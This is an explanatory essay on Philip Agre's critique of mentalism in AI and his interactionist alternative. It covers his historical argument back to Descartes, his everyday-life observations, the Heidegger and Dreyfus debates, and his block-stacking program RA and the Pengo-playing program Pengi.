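# Philip Agre's critique of mentalism and his interactionist alternative in AI

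## What Agre meant by mentalism, and how he thought AI acquired it

Philip Agre, an American computer scientist who became a social scientist, took his PhD at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1988 and later taught at the University of California, in San Diego and in Los Angeles. He used the word mentalism for the habit of looking inside the head for everything that explains behaviour, and argued that AI researchers had inherited this habit from the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes. In his alternative, interactionism, researchers first study the regular ways in which people (or robots, or ants) deal with their surroundings, and only then ask what must be going on inside them.

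Agre's critique mostly concerned the AI of the 1950s to the 1980s, when many researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. A typical program held a description of its surroundings, searched for a sequence of actions that would reach its goal, and then carried out that sequence. Agre worked in this tradition and built programs himself. He supported his critique with history, philosophy, notes on his own daily routines, working programs and some formal analysis. He defined his terms in the history and in his study of AI's vocabulary.

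### A taste in metaphors

In his dissertation, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), Agre used the word mentalism for any psychology or philosophy organised around metaphors of inside and outside. In this picture, every person has an inner space, the mind, whose contents differ in kind from the things in the outside world. Perceptions enter this space and behaviour comes out of it. In *Machinery and dynamics*, a chapter of his 1997 book, Agre traced the picture back past Descartes to the oldest Western ideas of the soul.

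He also counted behaviourism as mentalist. Behaviourists wanted a psychology without talk of minds, and the cognitive psychologists who displaced them wanted to bring minds back, but a psychology of stimuli coming in and responses going out still has the boundary in it. In the autobiographical essay *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, Agre (1997) credited this way of thinking to the French historian of ideas Michel Foucault, from whom he learned to ask whether two opposing schools might belong to a single intellectual formation, and how that formation arose.

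Agre used "mentalism" to mean a way of talking and theorising, and he objected to how it fills the head with very abstract objects such as search trees and sentences of logic. He accepted that people have machinery in their heads and often sit and think, and he wrote in his dissertation that he was "not saying that people don't have minds (what an awful thought!)". He conceded that nobody can formally disprove a way of talking and theorising. A researcher whose theory fails can always blame that particular theory and try another, without examining the metaphors that made it look plausible.

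Interactionism is also a preference for certain metaphors. Agre's list includes conversation, participation, metabolism, improvisation, turn-taking and servocontrol (the continual self-correction of a device such as a thermostat). These metaphors lead a theorist to look for structures and processes that cross the boundary of the head. Some may lie wholly inside the head, but an interactionist regards that as an unusual special case. Agre thought mentalism and interactionism were incompatible, even though many ideas in one have analogues in the other.

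### From gun-aiming devices to Descartes

Agre's account of how AI became mentalist begins in the Second World War. Engineers had built servomechanisms that aimed a gun by repeatedly sensing the target's position and pushing the gun toward the point of interception. Technically trained psychologists, including George Miller, noticed that one could describe such a device as pursuing a purpose, being aware of its surroundings and anticipating the future. One could similarly describe signal-detection equipment as making perceptual discriminations. In *Computation and Human Experience* (1997), Agre found the same combination in all these cases: a metaphor, a piece of mathematics, and a machine that physically realised the mathematics.

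After the war the recipe had an academic use. Behaviourism had arisen largely in reaction against introspection, in which people report on their own minds, and which behaviourists thought vague and impossible to reproduce. Psychologists now had machines whose workings were exact and which they could describe in terms of goals, and this made it scientifically respectable to talk about mental processes again.

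The stored-program computer then let researchers physically realise any piece of finite mathematics by writing a program, and the inside of the computer became what Agre called an "imaginative landscape" for ideas about thought. But the physics and chemistry that make digital computation possible operate only inside the machine. Researchers came to associate processes inside computers with thoughts inside minds, and each idea made the other more convincing. The earlier gun-aiming servomechanism, by contrast, worked only through continual exchange with its target, and Agre included servocontrol in his list of interactionist metaphors. By his account, then, the tradition had an interactionist machine near its start but began to focus on internal processes when the more powerful computer arrived.

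Agre traces these ideas to Descartes, although Thomas Hobbes and many after him, who described thinking as the working of machinery, seem closer to AI. Agre argues that the mechanists could propose only what the crude machines of their day let them imagine. Descartes had described the mind as a thinking thing with no extension in space, so he could prescribe elaborate rules for reasoning without asking what mechanism might follow them. AI's founders wanted that explanatory freedom, and the computer gave them both the freedom and a mechanism. Functionalism, the philosophical view that what makes a state mental is the role it plays rather than what it is made of, let them go on treating the result as a theory of mind.

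According to Agre, the founders of computational psychology kept Descartes's sense that each of us lives in a private interior facing an outside world, and his view of bodies and brains as physical objects under physical laws. Mathematics also stayed central, because the "clear and distinct ideas" on which Descartes built his theory of knowledge were primarily mathematical. But they changed the status of the mind. Descartes held that the mind contemplates mathematics and acts on the body without being a causal phenomenon itself, while the founders held that the mind is itself mathematical and that its mathematics specifies what the brain physically does.

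Researchers' attachment to mathematics affected what they chose to build. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, wrote early programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles. In such tasks, a description inside the machine can include everything about the object that could affect the outcome, and it hardly matters whether a formula is in working memory or on a sheet of paper. Agre thought these examples encouraged researchers to confuse representations with the things they represent. He acknowledged that researchers also had a practical reason to choose such tasks, because computer vision and robotics were so poorly developed that work on cognition would otherwise have had to wait for them.

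The evidence that AI's mentalism resembles Descartes's view of the mind is stronger than the evidence that it came from him. Agre described AI's founders as mostly avowed Cartesians, but he also wrote that they paid little attention to Descartes's actual analysis of thought, and they gave up the dualism for which he is best known. Nearly the same account would work if the computer were the main cause and Descartes were a useful name to invoke against behaviourists. The rest of Agre's argument, though, depends only on the weaker claim that researchers inherited their focus on the inner mind and could have rejected it.

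Agre believed that AI's philosophical inheritance affected its technical work. He subtitled his 1995 essay *The Soul Gained and Lost* "Artificial Intelligence as a Philosophical Project", and the philosopher Jethro Masís quotes him as holding that "AI is philosophy underneath". According to Masís's *Making AI Philosophical Again* (2014), Agre claimed that AI research programmes work out the philosophical systems they inherit, and that tensions within those systems reappear as technical impasses. On this view, researchers should study the impasses as clues to those tensions, which requires methods from outside technical research.

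### "Put it in the head"

Agre's argument from language is more specific, and easier to check against ordinary technical prose. He noticed that in AI, words that once referred to things in the world, such as "situation", "context", "object", "list", "map" and "problem", had become names for structures in the computer. Similarly, words for what people do had become names for processes in the computer. The clearest example is "search".

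He thought this harmless in itself, since programmers need names for their data structures and people extend words by metaphor all the time. Problems arise when researchers use the same words in a theory of how an agent acts. If a planning program takes as input a data structure called a "situation", it becomes very easy to confuse the situation a person is in with the "situation" stored in the person's head, and nobody teaches students to keep the two apart.

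According to Agre, once theorists have adopted mentalism, they answer every question with "put it in the head". If agents need to think about the world, theorists give them an internal copy of it. If agents need to work out what might happen, theorists give them an internal simulation, and if there are many possibilities, an internal search through them. Taken far enough, this policy reproduces the whole environment inside the agent as a world model, an internal representation meant to mirror the objects and relations outside. Agre complained that the resulting techniques are "not geared to living in the world, they are geared to replacing it".

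The older meanings of "search" and "list" suggested something different to Agre from their technical meanings in AI. In the everyday sense, a person searches an actual place, such as a messy workbench with the tin-snips buried in it. A list is on paper, perhaps the back of a bank statement, and it works because the shopper can look at it in the store. Agre reported that dozens of times he had given up on one of AI's technical notions, then found that the idea he wanted was much closer to the word's everyday meaning. This is one researcher's account of his own work, so it is weak evidence, but it does explain why he took the vocabulary so seriously.

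Agre's most pointed example of an insight gained and then dropped is Simon's ant. Simon described an ant crossing a beach and concluded that a fairly simple creature can behave in complicated ways because the ground it covers is complicated. Agre saw this as an example of interactionism. He used the word dynamics for regularities in how a kind of creature and a kind of world interact. The ant's dynamics were therefore everything that could be said about how the ant and the beach interacted. One page later, Agre observed, Simon set embodied creatures aside, said he was interested only in cognition, and turned to experiments on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Newell, Simon and their colleagues built models of such puzzle-solving that tracked its progress in the solver's short-term memory.

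Agre was unsure whether Simon meant to treat dealing with one's own memory as equivalent to dealing with a beach, but he regarded the two as opposites. He acknowledged that Simon had since co-written interesting work on how people use scratch paper and other external aids.

### The Plan

The idea that Agre examined most closely comes from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They rejected the extreme behaviourist view that organised activity consists of isolated responses to isolated stimuli. In Agre's reading, they went to the opposite extreme and held that all the organisation in activity comes from executing mental structures, which they called Plans.

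A Plan is hierarchical. A morning might consist of dressing, eating breakfast and answering letters, each of which breaks down into smaller activities and eventually into elementary actions. The lower levels need not exist at the outset, but they must be in place by the time the person executes the step they belong to. Miller, Galanter and Pribram assumed that people mostly retrieve stored Plans, and said little about how people make new ones. Later AI researchers instead worked hard on constructing plans and generally treated execution as a simple matter of running a program.

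The difficulty is that *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* uses the word "Plan" so broadly. It formally defines a Plan as "any hierarchical process in the organism" that can control the order of a sequence of operations. It also proposes, as a scientific hypothesis, that a Plan is "essentially the same as a program for a computer", and shortly afterwards extends the term to a rough sketch of a course of action. Agre pointed out that the book never gives "process" a technical definition, and that in practice "Plan" sometimes means a simple feedback loop and sometimes a tree-shaped symbolic structure like a diagrammed sentence. The second meaning prevailed in AI.

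This double meaning explains why dissent was so hard to express. A critic who says that people do not conduct their lives by executing plans is making the narrow claim that no program-like structure in the head dictates each action. A researcher used to the broad sense hears a denial that any coherent process orders what people do, which sounds absurd, or like a return to behaviourism. Agre described the same thing happening with world models. Critics who built a different kind of program fared little better, since colleagues could always redescribe it as having knowledge and executing plans, and conclude that it contained nothing new. *Ontologies in Design* (2025), a paper on the assumptions in large language models, takes up this point about AI's stretchable vocabulary in its conclusion.

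This seems the strongest of Agre's conceptual arguments, though it refutes a defence of planning theory and not the theory itself. Miller, Galanter and Pribram did show that one can find something plan-like in any human activity, if "Plan" is defined broadly enough. But this does not support the narrower claim that people have program-like structures in their heads, which researchers would have to argue for separately.

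### Two views of everyday activity

Against the planning view Agre set his own, point by point. The version in *Computation and Human Experience* runs roughly as follows.

| Question | Planning view | Agre's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the order in activity come from? | From a plan, a representation of the activity that the person has constructed and executed | From people's interactions with their worlds; representations may influence activity but do not mechanically determine it |
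| How do people act? | They construct and execute plans, and contingency is marginal | They improvise, continually deciding afresh what to do, and contingency is central |
| What is the world like for someone acting in it? | Hostile: acting rationally requires extensive efforts to anticipate difficulties | Benign: culture and experience give enough support that people need specific grounds before they worry |

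Agre used "benign" to mean that people live among familiar tools, places and customs, and can usually watch for trouble and deal with it as it comes. He could call life both improvised and routine without contradiction because he denied that a routine is a fixed script. People decide what to do each morning, and their mornings turn out much alike because people's relationship to their surroundings is fairly stable.

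Agre did not deny that people use plans. Following the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, he treated an everyday plan as one of many resources a person may consult in deciding what to do now. His 1988 dissertation stated flatly that the order in everyday life is not the product of any representation of it, but his 1997 book allowed that representations can have some influence. In the dissertation, the planning view was that activity is organised "solely" by plans; the book dropped "solely". Few researchers would have accepted the 1988 wording, and Agre admitted in the book that hardly anyone is aware of holding the planning view. He drew on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to explain why people adopt it without realising.

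### What a history of metaphors can prove

None of this shows that mentalist theories are false. A theory can be true wherever its metaphors come from. Calling the heart a pump borrows from engineering, and the heart does pump blood. Agre wrote that one can never make a "knock-down argument" out of the history and associations of words. He claimed only that they have heuristic value, as a way of reconnecting technical intuitions with the experiences they came from. Similarly, he thought that better descriptions of daily life do not disprove technical ideas, but that they prompt different intuitions and help in judging AI researchers' appeals to everyday intuition.

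Many of Agre's colleagues considered the Cartesian ancestry of their technical ideas interesting but incidental, because they thought such ideas should be judged by how well they work in practice. Agre replied that the way researchers understand their tests limits what they can learn from them. In a passage that Masís quotes, he argues that researchers who do not recognise a metaphor as a metaphor will interpret every sign of trouble as a technical difficulty and never as a symptom of something deeper.

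That reply commits him to a prediction that can be checked. He argued that if dividing mind from world so sharply is a mistake, mentalist work should keep covertly reuniting them, as when a theorist treats the world as though it were already in the head. Showing that such cases exist and cause the failures takes evidence from actual programs and from formal results on how much computation planning requires, rather than from the history of the words.

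Agre's term "mentalism" is open to the same objection he raised against "Plan". It covers both cognitive psychology and behaviourism and cannot be formally disproved, so a critic could fairly ask what it excludes. Agre can answer that Miller, Galanter and Pribram offered their idea as a scientific hypothesis, while he was naming a style of theorising. But that means mentalism can be judged only by the work people do in that style.

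Agre wrote that stunning technical successes for interactionism would be good evidence for it but probably would not settle its comparison with mentalism, because interactionists and mentalists treat different parts of life as typical. He had concentrated on ordinary routine, which AI researchers had rarely considered a problem, and he admitted that his work was weakest in the areas they generally considered central.

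In the 1997 essay, Agre recalled once believing that one could throw out AI's mentalist foundation and everything built on it, and start again. He still thought mentalism was responsible for much of what was wrong with the field, but he no longer thought a clean break was possible, because anyone trained in AI carries its habits into whatever they build next. He now recommended building systems, watching where they get stuck, and asking which inherited assumption is responsible.

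## What Agre took from Heidegger, Dreyfus and the observation of daily life

Agre worked out much of his alternative before he could make sense of the philosophers he later drew on. As a graduate student preoccupied with AI research on planning, he began filling notebooks with detailed stories from his own life, intending to collect examples of real planning. His ideas from the notebooks soon became so private that only a few friends could follow them. In his 1997 essay, Agre recalled that he then turned to philosophy and sociology to find words for what he had noticed.

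### Washing dishes with a notebook

With his fellow student David Chapman, Agre turned this note-taking into a method he called intermediation. When something interesting happened while he was washing dishes or taking out the trash, he wrote it down in as much detail as he could remember. He also invented names for whatever seemed relevant to a technical question. The names worked best at an intermediate level of abstraction, hence the term. One name was "hassle", a small trouble that recurs in a routine. After writing about silverware that kept slipping toward the garbage disposal, Agre began to notice hassles in other activities without trying to, especially ones that resembled those already in his notebook.

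Agre granted that someone who looks for hassles will find them, but he found that writing out a whole episode also raised questions unrelated to what he was looking for. Over a couple of years, these questions moved his picture of everyday life steadily away from the concepts he had learned in AI.

Other AI researchers used introspection to get ideas for programs. They defended it as inspiration rather than evidence, since a program had to work regardless of where the idea came from. Agre's notes had a similar purpose, but he was trying to remember episodes of concrete activity, whereas introspectors observe their own mental processes under specially controlled conditions. Another person in the room could have seen much of what he recorded. One evening, for example, he put records on his office turntable and took them off again about thirty times, writing down every detail, to check a hunch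 about which side would be facing up when he took a record out of its sleeve. He also watched other people and studied videotapes, though most of the stories in his dissertation are about himself.

### The bowls and the coat

The simplest regularity in the dissertation concerns a stack of bowls in a kitchen cupboard. People who use a bowl usually put it back on top of the stack. Suppose there are five bowls and the household uses only two of them. The first time someone puts one of those two back on top, it sits above all the unused bowls, and it stays above them because nobody puts an unused bowl on top. Once both bowls have been used and put back, the three unused bowls are at the bottom of the stack.

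The bowls become sorted because of a single habit, and because they fit into one another and stay where people leave them. Nobody needs to record how often people use each bowl, although an observer who saw only the result might think someone had sorted them by preference. The sinking is a dynamic, like those of Simon's ant on its beach, and Agre stressed that a dynamic is a theorist's description, not a structure in anyone's head. It also holds only while nothing interferes. A party can scramble the stack, and someone who notices the sinking may start putting bowls back differently.

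His second example took four days. One winter morning Agre, sick of his coat cluttering his office, left it on a file cabinet just outside the door. He walked in and tossed the door shut behind him as usual, but it didn't slam. He found an edge of the coat caught in the door jamb and moved it out of the way. The next day he did the same thing and again the door didn't slam, but he knew why immediately. On the third day he remembered the problem as he turned to go into the office, and moved the coat before shutting the door. On the fourth day he thought of it while he was putting the coat down, and placed it well away from the jamb.

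Each day, part of what he had learned the day before came to mind at an earlier point in the routine. Agre called this backward transfer and considered it one of the main ways routines evolve. By the fourth day he had a better routine for arriving at work, though he need not have stopped to plan it.

Agre drew from such cases his rule of machinery parsimony, which is to assume the simplest machinery consistent with the dynamics you understand. As the bowls show, the more of a regularity a theorist can trace to the way people and things interact, the less remains for the machinery to explain. So a researcher who thinks an extra mechanism is needed should first look at what people actually do. Agre wrote that people in his field had been getting prizes for inventing machinery, and suggested giving prizes for getting rid of it.

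The rule can mislead, because evolution need not produce simple designs. Agre raised the possibility that people are "horrendous kludges", though he doubted that this was true of the central part of the mind. He argued that a very simple architecture can support much of everyday thinking and acting. Even if he was right, people could still have a more complicated one.

One person's notes can establish that a pattern exists and suggest that a simpler mechanism might produce it. The example of the bowls hardly depends on Agre's testimony, since the reasoning applies to any stack that people treat in this way, but the example of the coat depends on his memory of when a thought occurred to him on four mornings. Backward transfer may be very common, or it may be unusually strong in Agre, who had spent years training himself to notice such things. He reported that noticing the effect speeds it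 up, and said he didn't know why.

The notes are weaker still as evidence about which mechanism is responsible. Agre admitted he could not say whether backward transfer would occur in every agent with sensible learning machinery. If it would, seeing it in people is almost no evidence about their own machinery. He told his readers that his stories were not scientific data and that they didn't have to believe them. He thought a researcher would be ready for rigorous experiments after about a hundred rounds of observation and theory, and he had been through two large rounds and several small ones.

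### Learning to read Heidegger

When Agre looked for people who claimed to know what was wrong with AI, he found Lucy Suchman and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. Dreyfus had taught a course on Heidegger at MIT in the 1960s. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalled that students from the AI Laboratory used to tell him that philosophers had failed to understand intelligence and that the laboratory was now succeeding. He came to think that AI researchers had unknowingly turned rationalist philosophy into a research programme, and that this programme would fail for reasons Heidegger had already given.

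Dreyfus's main argument was about relevance. Marvin Minsky, who headed the laboratory, had suggested giving programs descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, that listed the facts that normally matter in each. Dreyfus objected that a program would first have to recognise which situation it was in. It would need another description to do that, and so on without end. Brey (2001) notes that phenomenologists, philosophers who start from first-person experience, tend to write about science and technology in general and abstract terms, and credits Dreyfus with drawing specific conclusions about AI from their work.

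In March 1986 some of the laboratory's graduate students invited Dreyfus to give a talk on why AI researchers should study Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Dreyfus believed that Agre and Chapman's approach grew out of this talk and the discussion that followed. Agre recalled that his notebooks came first, and he had already written a laboratory memo called *Routines* in 1985. Both accounts could be right if Dreyfus gave Agre a language for ideas he already had in some form.

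In *Being and Time*, Heidegger starts from people at work among familiar things. A carpenter who is hammering is usually busy fixing a board, and the hammer matters to her through its part in that work rather than as a piece of metal on a wooden handle. Heidegger called this way of encountering equipment readiness-to-hand. He contrasted it with presence-at-hand, in which someone steps back and considers a thing as an object with properties. Dreyfus emphasised that adding the property "for hammering" to a bare object doesn't produce readiness-to-hand, because the property is just one more fact about the object and leaves out how hammers relate to nails, to building things and to the carpenter's skill.

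Agre also wrote about the background, meaning the surroundings that a person's current activity gives them no reason to single out. He admitted that the word was sloppy and that Heidegger did not use it. His best illustration is a desk in an Oxford robotics laboratory, where wires, tools and manuals covered most of the surface around a computer terminal. Agre had been reading his email there for some time. He had found a bare patch for his keys and laid a sheet of paper on top of the heap, which conveniently tilted it toward him. Then he wanted to write on the paper but had no flat surface. He saw the heap as clutter for the first time and shoved it all out of the way.

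Agre had used the same things as a paper rest a little earlier. What counted as a single object also depended on what he was doing, since he had treated a collection of unrelated items first as one surface and then as one obstacle.

A new significance can also persist. In his Oxford office, Agre regularly had to lean past an electric kettle to unplug the transformer for his tape recorder. One evening the kettle was directly in front of his face, so he pushed it back. The next evening he pushed it back before leaning over, although it was no more in his way than on a dozen earlier evenings when he had worked around it. As with the coat, he now responded earlier in the routine.

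Agre could make little of Heidegger at first. He had been trained to think that language is either formally precise or hopelessly vague, and that his job was to turn the vague kind into the precise kind, so he tried to read every text as a specification for a mechanism. Agre observed that phenomenology sounds like mysticism to technical people who read it this way. He began to make progress when he stopped trying to make the texts formally precise and read them as descriptions of what ordinary activity is like.

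A description of what it is like to use a hammer doesn't specify what happens in the carpenter's brain. In the last chapter of his dissertation, Agre therefore distinguished between what happened in an episode (the dynamics), what it was like (the phenomenology), and what about his brain led him to act as he did (the machinery). He accepted that a great deal of unconscious processing might lie between the machinery and the experience, but he believed that the three were closely connected and left open why.

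Dreyfus and Suchman also led him to *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied how people cooperate to maintain social order from moment to moment. Agre used this work, and Suchman's, to explain why everyday instructions can be so short. His directions from his home in Boston to the subway included turning left "up the hill" and taking the first right. The walker had to see which hill he meant and know not to count a driveway as a street.

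Agre took more specific ideas and findings from other writers. Alfred Schutz had described everyday social interactions as carefully as Heidegger had described routine activity. The anthropologist Jean Lave had found that people who did badly on school arithmetic tests could do complex calculations very well while shopping in a supermarket. The psychologist James Gibson used the word "affordance" for what an object lends itself to, as a handle lends itself to grasping.

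### The cup I am drinking from

Agre tried to put some of this into technical form with deictic representation. A conventional AI program might give each cup its own name, such as CUP-37. If the program drinks from CUP-37 on Monday and CUP-38 on Tuesday, it needs a general rule about cups, and a way to apply that rule to CUP-38, to use what it learned on Monday. It must also work out which physical object is CUP-37. Agre had three identical green mugs in his office, and it rarely mattered which one he was using.

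Agre proposed representing a cup as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from. This picks it out indexically, by its relation to the agent, and functionally, by its role in what the agent is doing. The agent can register facts about it, such as the-cup-I-am-drinking-from-is-empty. Whatever the agent knows about dealing with an empty cup will then apply to any cup it is drinking from, without a separate step of generalising. But the agent can't tell Monday's cup from Tuesday's unless they differ in some way that matters to the activity.

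Agre warned that the hyphenated names are for the theorist's convenience and are not phrases in the agent's head. A pattern of interaction connects the agent to a particular cup. Agre kept his own cup on a coaster a little to his left, looked at it as he reached for it, and put it back in the same place. At a formal dinner, where several people's glasses stand close together, maintaining the connection can take some reasoning and negotiation.

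One object can also have two roles at once, and this leads to characteristic mistakes. At an outdoor café, Agre put his coffee mug on his newspaper to stop it blowing away. When he picked up the mug a little later to drink, the newspaper started to blow away again. A friend of his went to the office water cooler both to drink and to get drops of water for his nose, which was dry because he was snorting cocaine. After the cooler was moved, he went to the right place whenever he was thirsty, but for a couple of weeks he kept going to the old place when his nose was dry.

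These mistakes are to be expected if people keep track of things by role. If the friend had consulted a single record of the cooler's location every time, he should have corrected both habits together. But he might have had such a record and failed to consult it when acting out of habit, so the story is not enough to establish how he represented the cooler.

The idea resembles readiness-to-hand in that a thing matters through its part in what someone is doing, not as an individual object with properties. Agre said that Heidegger's analysis of significance had influenced the idea, and that the idea was closely related to Gibson's affordances. In his 1997 book, in a passage Dreyfus quotes, Agre called the correspondence with Heidegger "a rough analogy". It is rough partly because Heidegger was describing how people encounter things, while Agre also wanted to say what a mechanism must keep track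 of.

### Objections from readers of Heidegger

Dreyfus thought that Agre had understood Heidegger better in one respect than Dreyfus himself had. In 1986 Dreyfus had taken the ready-to-hand to be a special class of things, equipment. He saw from Agre's work that Heidegger meant something more basic. A person absorbed in leaving a room responds to the possibility of going out and doesn't experience the door as an object.

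But Dreyfus argued that Agre lost this insight by turning both the functions of things and their relevance into represented facts. His evidence was Pengi, a program Agre and Chapman wrote that plays a video game using deictic representation. When an ice cube with a certain function is close to the player, a rule dictates the response, such as kicking it. The programmers decided in advance everything that could be relevant, and the program learns nothing. In Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger, people feel drawn to act by a situation, respond flexibly, and sense whether they are making it better or worse. Dreyfus concluded that Agre had avoided the problem of relevance rather than solving it, and called his approach a dead end.

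Dreyfus's criticism of Pengi on learning was right, and Agre had made the same point in 1988. Agre restricted his dissertation to adults acting alone in settled routines, offered no learning scheme, and acknowledged that he and Chapman had chosen Pengi's categories themselves.

Agre did have a proposal about relevance, based on walking the three blocks to the subway on about 400 mornings. He had learned where puddles collected and when to expect a delivery worker with a handtruck, and these things came to mind when they mattered. Agre argued that experienced people therefore don't need to prove that an action is safe. They go ahead unless a difficulty comes to mind, and their culture helps compensate when this policy fails. This addresses Dreyfus's question about how people know what is relevant, but it depends on a history of experience that Pengi did not have.

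The charge about represented functions is harder to assess. Agre wanted machinery that could take part in the patterns of interaction that accompany the experience of being drawn to act, but he did not try to program the experience itself. So the disagreement is about whether that experience contributes something that rules like Pengi's can't. Dreyfus thought it did, because a skilled person's sense that a situation is improving or worsening guides their response. He did not think this ruled out a physical mechanism, and he looked to the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of brain dynamics for a better basis.

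Jethro Masís goes further, arguing that the openness of human existence, as Heidegger understood it, cannot be programmed. For Heidegger, people have to make something of their own existence, which is not a set of properties already there. Masís reasons that there is therefore no finished program for a machine to run. He adds that anything one could program would, for that reason, not be what Heidegger meant by the ontological, the level at which Heidegger asks what it is to exist. But this makes the conclusion true largely by definition, and it gives an engineer no particular task at which a program must fail.

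Masís's complaint about how Agre used Heidegger has more force. He quotes a lecture in which Heidegger said it had never occurred to him to claim that the essence of man lies in knowing how to handle knives and forks or use the tram. Heidegger had described everyday dealings in order to approach a larger question about the world. According to Masís, Agre took parts of the first division of *Being and Time* out of that context and lost something essential when he translated them into technical terms.

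Agre did read Heidegger selectively, and said that Division I was the relevant text for his purposes. But he never claimed much of what Masís's argument denies about his program. He wrote that Pengi was designed for a certain collection of dynamics, not for all human activity, and that it was "not truly in the world". He also wrote in his 1997 book, in a line Masís quotes, that "Pengi does not understand what it is doing". He held that the final test of an engineering proposal is whether it works.

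## Two programs built to test the alternative

Agre tried out his ideas in two programs. He wrote the first in 1984 and 1985 and called it the running argument system, a name he later shortened to RA. It stacks simulated blocks. Agre built it the way MIT had taught him to build AI systems, and its faults led him to the ideas behind the second program, Pengi, which plays a video game.

### Deciding again on every cycle

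In conventional planning research, a planner produces a plan and a simpler program called the executive carries it out. The executive has the steps but not the reasons for them, so it can go on to a step that no longer makes sense. Agre wanted a program that would reconsider its reasons at every moment. On each cycle of its clock, his running argument system applies rules that propose actions and rules that object to them. It then takes the proposed actions that have no standing objection against them.

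The rules filled perhaps forty pages of code, and running them all from scratch would have taken about five minutes. This was too slow, because Agre wanted new commands about ten times a second.

His solution depended on his claim that everyday life is mostly routine. If an agent has done most things before, it has also done most of its reasoning before and can store it. Agre used dependency maintenance, a technique from the 1970s for recording the reasons behind each conclusion. For example, a rule might propose grasping an object when the program is trying to grasp it and the hand is on it. The first time this rule fires for block B, the program adds a logic gate to a circuit. From then on, the gate switches the proposal on whenever both conditions hold for B and off when either stops holding, so the rule never has to run for B again. Other gates produce a conclusion only while some further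 condition is absent, so an objection can cancel a proposal.

A gate records only what its conclusion depended on. Agre gave the example of someone who works out how to flip a pancake on a camping trip. To flip pancakes at home later, that person needs to remember the pancake, the spatula and the movement of the wrist, but not the mosquito bites.

All the gates operate in parallel, so the circuit can repeat a long chain of old reasoning on every cycle with little delay. The program runs rules only for what is new, but it behaves as though it had run every rule on every cycle.

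### Stacking blocks

The program's world contained a table, four blocks labelled A to D, and a hand. Agre first asked the program to put B on C. The hand carried B into the side of C, which triggered an objection to pushing the block the hand was heading for. The objection cancelled the proposal to move left. Nothing cancelled the proposal to move up, so the hand slid B up the side of C. Once B had cleared the top, the objection lapsed and the hand moved left again.

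In a longer task, Agre asked for block D to be put on block C and then block A on block B. While reaching for A, the hand knocked D off C. This undid the first half of the task, so the reasons for working on the second half no longer held. The hand went after D as it fell, picked it up and put it back. Agre admitted that most planning programs for blocks would not have knocked D off.

Deciding afresh did not give the program foresight either. When B was resting on C and Agre asked the program to put C on B, the hand grasped C and lifted it to get it above B. B rose too, so the hand and both blocks floated off the screen. Agre had not written rules for such cases.

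Agre mainly wanted to know how much stored reasoning would carry over from one task to another. He returned the program to its state just after the first task and then gave it three tasks: the first task again, the same block with a new destination, and the first task with the blocks renamed E to H. The table gives the number of rules that fired at the main points.

| Point in the task | B on C, first time | B on C, repeated | B on D | F on G, after renaming |
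|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 229 | 1 | 34 | 159 |
| Hand reaches the block | 89 | 0 | 1 | 45 |
| Hand starts to carry it | 116 | 0 | 85 | 64 |
| Block hits another block | 124 | 0 | no collision | 96 |

When the program repeated the task, it needed only one rule, because Agre had abruptly moved the blocks back to their starting positions. The circuit handled everything after that. The program was faster but no better at the task, and it bumped B into C as before. When the destination was D, almost all the reasoning about picking up B carried over.

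Renaming the blocks changed only the letters in the task, yet the program had to run 159 rules on the first cycle. Some general reasoning about goals and arguments carried over because it mentioned no particular block. But the gate for grasping B was useless for grasping F, so the rule had to fire again and build a duplicate. Rules that mention two blocks are worse, because the number of gates they need can grow with the square of the number of blocks. Agre pointed out that on an assembly line, the program would keep building similar circuits and never reuse them.

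He blamed the way the program perceived its world. On every cycle, it received a complete list of facts such as "B is on A" and "the hand is touching C", with every object already named. He asked, "What perceptual system knows what the objects it senses are called?" Planning researchers drew their blocks with letters on them, like children's toy blocks, and Agre thought this had kept them from noticing how odd the assumption was. They regarded the names as a simplification that let them leave perception to others. Agre argued that the names made planning itself harder, because the researchers then needed elaborate machinery to find the similarities between situations that differed only in the names of the objects.

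The completeness of the list also caused trouble. A person with two equally good things to do often starts with whichever they see first. The program had access to everything at once, so it needed extra rules to break ties, and then had to resolve conflicts among those rules. Agre eventually gave up and made "and" in a request mean "and then".

The experiment is small, but its result follows directly from how the program stores its reasoning, so more trials would hardly change it. It shows that named objects and simple gates work badly together, but it leaves open which of the two to give up. Soar, a system that Allen Newell was developing with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, summarised its past reasoning in new rules, and other researchers used variables so that a lesson about one object could apply to another. Agre objected that matching such rules against the facts could take a great deal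 of computation. He kept the gates and dropped the names, in line with machinery parsimony.

### Playing Pengo

Agre's first attempts to build a program around his new ideas were too ambitious, and he was despairing of them when David Chapman wrote Pengi. Agre and Chapman (1987) described Pengi as a program that engages in complex and apparently planned activity without explicit models of the world.

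In the game Pengo, the player controls a penguin in a maze of ice cubes. Bees chase the penguin and can kill it by stinging it or kicking a cube into it. The penguin can kill bees only by kicking cubes into them. The bees move partly at random, so a long sequence of moves planned in advance is likely to fail.

Pengi has a visual system and a central system. The visual system can perform about twenty operations, based on Shimon Ullman's theory of human vision. Many of them use Pengi's six markers, which work rather like a finger kept on a spot in the picture. One operation moves a marker to a nearby bee, and others test whether two marked objects line up or whether there is empty space between them. A marker on a moving object moves with it. Agre and Chapman called a recurring pattern of such operations a visual routine.

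The central system consists of several hundred logic gates. It has no memory, though the results of each visual operation remain available for one extra cycle. The positions of the markers record much of what Pengi needs to keep track of.

In an ordinary attack, Pengi keeps one marker on the penguin and another on the bee that currently matters most. It moves a third among the other bees in case one becomes more dangerous or easier to hit, and a fourth among nearby ice cubes until it finds a usable projectile. The cube must be stationary and have a clear path to the bee, and the bee must not be both heading for the cube and closer to it than the penguin is. Pengi then lines the penguin up with the cube, moves it next to the cube and has it kick. It checks the conditions throughout, and if the bee moves out of line, the reason for the attack disappears and Pengi does something else.

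The gates refer to the-bee-I-am-attacking, in the deictic style described earlier, rather than to individual bees by name, so they work the same way whichever bee that is. This avoids the renaming problem. But because Pengi's circuit is fixed and stores no new reasoning, it could not test Agre's conjecture that deictic representation would let stored lessons carry over to new objects.

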